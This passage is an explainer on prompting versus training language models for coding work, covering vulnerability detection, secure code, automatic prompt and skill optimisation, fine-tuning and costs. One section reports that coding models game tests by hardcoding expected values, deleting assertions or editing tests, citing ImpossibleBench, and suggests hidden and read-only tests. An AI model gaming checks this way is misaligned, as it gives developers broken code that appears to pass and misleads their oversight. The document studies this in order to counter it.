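Newer models alone did not solve the single-function version of the problem. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* reports that the models it tested got 7–18% of PrimeVul's pairs right. The procedure around the model mattered more. Four cooperating GPT-4o agents got 18.6% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right, while a 2026 system that first writes down how the code is supposed to behave reached 64%. *MetaVul* (2026) kept the same model but searched automatically for a better procedure, and it beat the other GPT-4o methods it was compared with.

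A single function may also lack the information needed to answer the question. Risse and colleagues argued in 2025 that whether a function is vulnerable often depends on the code that calls it. If so, rewording the question can't make up for leaving that code out of the prompt.

Agents can look for that code themselves. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The agents could read the whole repository. An agent got credit only if Claude Opus 5.5 judged that it had explained the cause of the flaw. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Opus 5.5 itself 74.0%, while the weakest model, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%.

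These figures aren't comparable with the ones from 2024. Every change contained a flaw, and an agent could report several problems and get credit if one was right. GPT-6 Sol's first finding identified the flaw in about half of the cases. The researchers also gave the agents repaired versions of the changes, and the judge never ruled that an agent had found the removed flaw. But this doesn't show how many of the other warnings were false.

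The clearest improvement came from a better model. With the same agent program and reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed and missed only four that the older model found, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Specialised security programs, which change both the instructions and the working procedure, had mixed results. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.3 points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code program raised Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 points on the changes it completed, at about ten times the cost. Yang and colleagues didn't vary the prompt alone, or compare agents that could run code with agents that could only read it, so it is still unknown how much changing the prompt or running code helps.

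In 68% of the misses, an agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. For example, a nine-line change to curl left a request pointing to memory that the program would already have freed. All eight agents reported a problem in the affected file, but four described a memory leak and the GPT agents described a logic error. Telling an agent to look more carefully is unlikely to fix such mistakes. Asking it to trace how an attacker's input would reach the fault, or to demonstrate the fault with a test, would at least give a reviewer something to check.

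### Asking for secure code

A general request for security does little to make generated code secure. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write the server side of web applications and then attacked the results. They could exploit about half of the programs that worked correctly. Reminders about security reduced the vulnerabilities, but several models then wrote fewer working programs.

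Agents on larger projects did no better. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 feature requests from real projects. Human developers had introduced a vulnerability when they implemented the same features. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% of the solutions worked but only 10.5% were also secure. Adding hints about possible vulnerabilities to the requests didn't solve the problem. The share of secure solutions should be higher for ordinary features, since these tasks were chosen because people had made security mistakes on them. Newer models have also replaced the ones used in both studies.

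"Make it secure" doesn't specify what an attacker must not be able to do. For the refund feature, a developer can name the risk and ask for a test:

```
Only the customer who made a booking may cancel it. Reject a request
that uses another customer's booking number, and leave the booking
and the refund unchanged. Add a test that attempts this.
```

This gives the agent a condition to meet and the reviewer a way to check it. It covers only the risks the developer thought of, so the code still needs a separate security review.

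### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Suppose `freeSeats` has a bug, and a developer tells an agent only to make `testFreeSeatsAfterBooking` pass. The test books three of ten seats and expects seven to be free, so this method passes:

```
int freeSeats() {
    return 7;
}
```

The method is useless for any other booking, but it does what the prompt asked. Deleting the assertion would also satisfy the prompt. Like other incomplete requests, this one replaces the goal with one sign that the goal has been met. Training may add to the problem because, as Zhong and colleagues note, companies commonly reward models for passing tests when training them to write code.

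*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models take such shortcuts. The researchers altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so a model could pass only by violating the task. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for the values being tested. Telling GPT-5 to stop if a test contradicted the task almost eliminated the cheating on short contest problems but helped much less on the SWE-bench tasks.

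These tests could not be passed honestly, so the rates don't measure how often a model cheats when it could solve the problem properly. They do show that an agent told to pass a test may not report that the test is wrong. The fact that an agent submitted its work is also weak evidence that the work is correct. Jarmak describes a model that submitted a solution in every trial, but only 44% of those solutions passed an independent check.

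A better prompt states the behavior and treats the tests as a check on it:

```
Fix freeSeats so that it returns capacity minus booked seats for
every room. Don't change the tests or write code for their particular
values. If a test contradicts this, stop and tell me.
```

The developer should also make the test files read-only and keep a few tests that the agent can't see. A hidden test that books four seats and checks that six are still free would catch the method above.

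## Deciding when to optimise the prompt automatically or train the model

For each fix to the refund prompt, the developer worked out why a test had failed, edited the prompt and ran the test again. A program can repeat this cycle hundreds of times by itself. If no wording works, or if the prompt that works is too long to send a million times, a team can train the model on solved cases instead. Both approaches need many tasks with reliable scores or answers, and both can produce a prompt or model that works only on those tasks.

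### Letting a program search for the prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one such program. A team gives it a simple starting prompt, a set of tasks, a way to score the answers and a limit on the number of runs. The program then does the following:

1. It splits the tasks into a practice set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. It picks a prompt from those it has kept and runs it on a few practice tasks. It saves the scores along with any text that the scoring produced, such as compiler errors.
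3. It shows a language model the prompt, the record of the runs and the feedback, and asks for a rewritten prompt that addresses what went wrong.
4. It runs the new prompt on the same practice tasks. If the score improves, it keeps the new prompt and scores it on the whole selection set.
5. When it reaches the limit, it returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

In the second step, the program doesn't always pick the prompt with the best average. Suppose it has kept three prompts for the booking project, with these scores:

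| Prompt | Refunds | Cancellations | Seat counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

C trails A on every task, so the program drops C. A leads on two tasks and B on one, so the program picks A to revise two thirds of the time and B one third. If it always revised A, it would never build on whatever B gets right about cancellations. In a test on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always revising the leader.

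Agrawal and colleagues also compared their prompt-search program with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Across six tasks, Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 with the starting prompts, 48.9 after reinforcement learning with 24,000 runs per task, and 54.9 after the prompt search with about 3,900. Reinforcement learning scored higher than the prompt search only on a set of competition mathematics problems. It might have done better with more runs, since some projects the researchers cite used hundreds of thousands.

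The resulting prompts were mostly detailed instructions. They scored higher than those from MIPROv2, an optimiser that also adds worked examples, and were up to 9.2 times shorter.

None of the six tasks was software work. In early tests on code, GPT-4o wrote programs for a specialised AMD chip. With up to ten rounds of compiler and speed feedback, its programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. The prompt search raised this to 30.52%. The researchers deliberately let the search "overfit" by giving it the same tasks it had to solve. That makes sense for a team that wants those particular programs, but it doesn't show how well the prompts would work on new tasks.

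### Improving skills automatically

A program can revise a skill in much the same way. In the original SkillsBench experiments, the agents that wrote their own skills never tested or revised them. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added those steps. An agent runs a skill on training tasks, reads the records, writes one or two revised versions and scores them on validation tasks. A separate reviewer rejects any version that makes no real change or that the agent never opened. The agent can write up to four versions of each skill. Its instructions for this work are also a skill, which the researchers had it improve beforehand.

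They tested the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks using the Codex agent with GPT-6 Luna, five times per task. The success rates in percent were:

| Skill | All 83 tasks | 14 software tasks | 7 cybersecurity tasks | 14 science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| Written by the agent without testing | 42.9 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 42.9 |
| Human-curated | 56.4 | 47.1 | 68.6 | 67.1 |
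| Optimised, original procedure | 55.9 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 60.0 |
| Optimised, improved procedure | 60.7 | 65.7 | 51.4 | 57.1 |

The 15-point gain over no skill is good evidence that revision with feedback works. The 4.3-point lead over human-curated skills is much weaker evidence, because 83 tasks are too few to rule out chance for a gap of that size. Human-curated skills were also clearly ahead in cybersecurity, science and finance. The revised skills led by 18.6 points on software tasks, but that result comes from only 14 tasks.

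Each skill served a single benchmark task, so its value depends on how similar the training tasks were to that task, which Tao and colleagues don't report. The optimising agent could also read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions. In one case, the task was to export the parts of a 3D scene, and the agent exported the individual parts correctly but got a combined file wrong. It compared its work with the program that had generated the expected answers, found the rule for grouping the parts, and put that rule into a script. The new skill passed all five test runs, where the starting skill had failed every time. The script is a real improvement, but the agent got the rule from the program that generated the answers, and few teams have such a program for their own work.

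### Overfitting to the scoring tasks

A search can seem to succeed by luck. If a task passes in 20% of runs regardless of the skill's content, a program that tries up to five useless revisions and stops at the first pass has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of reporting a repair.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, measured how often this happens. They took 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with an initial skill, and had several methods revise the skill for up to five rounds, stopping at the first pass. They then ran each final skill three more times:

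| Method | Tasks repaired during the search | Average number passed when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Initial skill, unrevised | – | 7.0 |
| SkillRevise | 17 | 7.3 |
| CoEvoSkills | 17 | 13.0 |
| SkillPlumber, Tan and colleagues' method | 24 | 22.0 |

The skills from SkillRevise were hardly better than the unrevised ones, so many of its apparent repairs were lucky runs. SkillPlumber's skills performed much better. Before SkillPlumber revises a skill, a model labels each instruction in it as followed, not followed or not applicable in the agent's run. An instruction that the agent followed before failing may be wrong, while one it ignored may only need clearer wording. Without these labels, SkillPlumber repaired 19 tasks instead of 24.

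Rerunning a skill shows whether its success on a task is reliable, but not whether it would help with a different task. In all these tests, the methods revised and scored each skill on the same task. Checking whether a skill has overfitted to that task requires tasks that the search never used, as with hand-written prompts.

The scoring also needs care. If weak tests give a high score to a prompt that leads the model to return 7 for every room, the search may keep that prompt. Details of wording can also affect the score in ways that a developer would be unlikely to predict. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed their search to look for prompts that hurt performance, it found that adding trivia about honey, rivers and dolphins to a mathematics prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score from 76% to 10%. The model had begun to copy the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

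### Training vectors instead of choosing words

Before a language model does anything else with a prompt, it turns each token into a vector. Most possible vectors don't correspond to any word, but the model can still process them. Prompt tuning uses this by placing m extra vectors before the input x, so that the model receives

[p₁ … pₘ; x]

Training starts with arbitrary values for the vectors. For each solved case, a program measures the probability the model gives to the correct answer, calculates how each number in p₁ to pₘ affects that probability, and adjusts the numbers slightly to increase it. The original method keeps the model's weights fixed, so with 200 vectors of 768 numbers each, the program trains 153,600 numbers. By comparison, CodeT5-base, a small code model from 2021, has 220 million weights. Another version trains the vectors and the weights together.

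In *No More Fine-Tuning?*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested prompt tuning on CodeT5 and on CodeBERT, an even smaller model. They don't say whether they kept the weights fixed. Some of their prompts were ordinary words, such as "The code [X] is [Z]", with the code at X and the answer at Z. These prompts have no vectors to train, so they must have trained the model itself. They probably also trained it when the prompts did contain trainable vectors, because they used the same training settings as for fine-tuning. The results therefore mostly compare two ways of presenting a task during training.

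With full training sets, prompt tuning was slightly better than fine-tuning. CodeBERT's accuracy in finding defective code rose from 62.1% to 64.2%, and CodeT5-base's BLEU score for code summaries rose from 19.2 to 19.8. The advantage for summaries was larger with only 100 to 1,000 training cases, where BLEU scores were about 27–28% higher than with fine-tuning. For defects, CodeBERT reached only 56.2% with 128 cases of each kind, compared with 55.3% for fine-tuning. About 55% of the code in that dataset is free of defects, so a program that always answered "clean" would have done about as well. Wang, Peng and colleagues also reported the best of several prompts for each task, which favours prompt tuning.

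*Adapting Knowledge Prompt Tuning for Enhanced Automated Program Repair* (2025) later found again that prompt tuning had its clearest advantage over fine-tuning with only 1 to 32 examples. But prompt tuning never became common with the strongest models, probably because most developers reach those models through an interface that accepts only text. They can't insert a vector or calculate how it affects the answer. These models also follow written instructions well, so a developer with 20 examples can put some of them in the prompt.

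### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

For each solved case, with input F and answer tokens a₁ to aₙ, a fine-tuning program calculates the loss

loss = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | F, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The loss covers only the answer, so the model learns to produce answers without also learning to write the inputs.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of the tables of weights, or matrices, in the model:

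W′ = W + (α / r) × U × V

W is the original matrix and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, U is 4,096 × 16 and V is 16 × 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as W. After training, a team can add the correction to W, so the model runs as fast as before. Alternatively, the team can keep the adapter as a separate file and use one base model for several projects.

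Either kind of training can do lasting damage to a model's other abilities, while putting project code in the prompt does not. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned six small models on the private C++ code of a department at Tencent, and the models' average score on HumanEval fell from 44.7% to 34.0%.

### Prompting or training on private code

The same Tencent experiment compared both approaches at predicting the next line of code. The researchers used 120,000 files, with about 401 million tokens, either as training data or as a pool for looking up similar code. The models had 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Over 50,000 test cases, the average share of lines that exactly matched the original was:

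| Method | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain model | 24.8 |
| Five random pieces of code in the prompt | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.2 |
| Five similar pieces, found by the best embedding model | 49.2 |
| Five similar pieces, found by BM25 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning and BM25 | 57.4 |

Looking up similar code worked better than training the model, and combining the two worked best. But lookup increased the average input from 246 to about 2,500 tokens and cut the server's text-processing speed by 78%.

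Finkler, Janssen and colleagues at IBM (2026) found the opposite in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*. They used 200,000 training pairs from a private C/C++ database system and 316,609 from a private Java application. Each pair consisted of some code and the piece that should follow it, such as the arguments of a function call. They scored answers by the number of edits needed to correct them. Two models with 8 billion weights did better after fine-tuning than when given similar pairs in the prompt. The fine-tuned models could also do significantly better than much larger models that had not been fine-tuned.

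In one example, two models had to complete a call to a project's logging function. GPT-OSS-120B received the whole file up to that point but still left out required arguments and didn't follow the project's format. It took at least 30 seconds, while a smaller, fine-tuned IBM model produced usable values for every required argument in about a second.

The choice of lookup method may explain part of the disagreement. The IBM team used embeddings, and at Tencent fine-tuning also beat three of the four embedding models. Copying may explain more of the disagreement. The IBM team excluded every file containing a test case from the training data and checked that the desired answer didn't occur elsewhere in that data. Tencent also tested on separate files and removed duplicate files, but single lines could still recur across the codebase, and a lookup can find these for the model to copy. Fine-tuning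 also teaches a model where to stop, which mattered to the IBM developers because they found long completions tedious to trim.

Neither experiment ran the completed code or included a coding agent that could search the project on its own. Their results apply mainly to completions that appear as a developer types and have to arrive within a second or two.

Training teaches format, as worked examples do. In *RTLRepoCoder* (2025), fine-tuning on projects in Verilog, a language for designing chips, raised exact matches by 37.1 points. Before fine-tuning, the model answered one of the paper's two illustrated cases with a meaningless comment and the other with the word `endmodule`. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning what kind of answer the task required.

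A small trained model can also be enough for a narrow classification task. In *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a prompt with two similar examples had an F1 score of 61.5%, compared with 59.3% for a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash. But a fine-tuned CodeBERT, with only 125 million weights, scored higher than both.

### Languages with very little public code

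Training has a clearer advantage when a model barely knows a language. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, translated standard coding problems into Gleam and MoonBit, two languages whose first stable versions date from 2024. They compared prompts with several kinds of training, all using low-rank adapters. The table shows pass@1 in percent, averaged over ten runs:

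| Model and method | HumanEval, Gleam | Hard problems, Gleam | Hard problems, MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, five similar examples | 15.5 | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no examples | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 24.7 | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Its base version, pretrained further | 33.0 | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| The same, with instruction tuning added | 56.2 | 26.1 | 32.6 |

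Fine-tuning used functions with descriptions, and the researchers found 13,534 of these in Gleam and 2,444 in MoonBit. Further pretraining could use whole files and documentation, which gave it 28.3 million tokens for Gleam, about eight times as many as fine-tuning had. Further pretraining probably worked better largely because it had more data.

Further pretraining can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers applied it to the base version and then added instruction tuning with simple arithmetic:

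new weights = further-pretrained base + (instruction-tuned model − original base)

The difference in brackets is what instruction tuning changed. Adding it takes very little computation and raised scores by 12 points on average, but it requires an open model whose maker released both versions.

Most of the untrained models' failures were syntax errors. Five similar examples reduced these errors by about 15%, and extracts from the documentation by about 9%. After training, syntax errors caused fewer than 20% of failures, so training had taught the models the language's grammar.

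Despite these results, a team with a private language should try a current agent with a compiler before training a model. Every model tested had one attempt without a compiler, and GPT-4o's training data ends in 2023. In the esoteric languages, an interpreter helped GPT-5.4 far more than worked examples did. The choice also depends on the model's size. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of the rare language Pharo, cites earlier work in which small models benefited from fine-tuning while larger ones responded better to prompts.

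### What five examples cost over a million calls

Suppose a tool puts five worked examples of 400 tokens each in every prompt. That adds 2,000 tokens per call, or 2 billion tokens over a million calls. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the examples cost $2,000. If the examples are the same every time and the provider charges a tenth of the price for cached text, the cost falls to about $200. Examples chosen separately for each request mostly don't get this discount.

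Training could make the examples unnecessary. Wang, Gao and colleagues needed 23.2 hours on eight GPUs to train their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, or about 186 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $371. Preparing the data and testing the result might take 40 hours of work at $100 an hour, for another $4,000. The number of calls at which training pays for itself is

calls = cost of training / saving per call = $4,371 / $0.002 ≈ 2.2 million

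With cached examples, it would take about 22 million calls.

This covers only the first training run. An adapter corrects one set of weights, so a new base model requires a new adapter. If the team retrains twice a year, at $371 and 20 hours of work each time, the first year costs $9,113 and the break-even point rises to about 4.6 million calls. A team that had been paying by the token may also have to run its own server. One GPU at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, although the team then stops paying for tokens.

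Changes to the project's own code add to the upkeep. At Tencent, building a BM25 index of the whole codebase took two minutes, so a team can update its examples every night. By contrast, a fine-tuned model reflects only the code that existed before its last training run.

Prompts and skills are easier to move to a new model, though they may lose some of their value. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 solved nine of the 52 tasks with its own initial skills, 17 with skills revised using GPT-5.5, and 26 with skills revised using Opus itself.

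Searching for a better skill costs little by comparison. Tao and colleagues' method used about 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens per skill. At the same $1 per million tokens, the input costs less than $9, even without a discount for cached text. Creating tasks with trustworthy tests is likely to cost far more than the search.

Small differences in quality can matter more than all these costs. If one option fails one percentage point more often, a million calls include 10,000 extra failures. If a developer spends one minute on each, that adds about 167 hours of work, which costs far more than the examples.

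Training is therefore most likely to be worthwhile for a narrow task with many thousands of solved cases and millions of calls a year. It can also make sense at lower volumes if a company can't send its code to an outside provider and has to use a small model of its own, or if answers must arrive within a second. An automatic prompt search suits a task that a team runs often and can score reliably, but it is hardly worth setting up for a request that a developer types once.

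The booking team has a few thousand solved tests, which may be enough to train a small model. But if the team asks for 300 assertions a week, including five examples in every prompt costs only about $31 a year.
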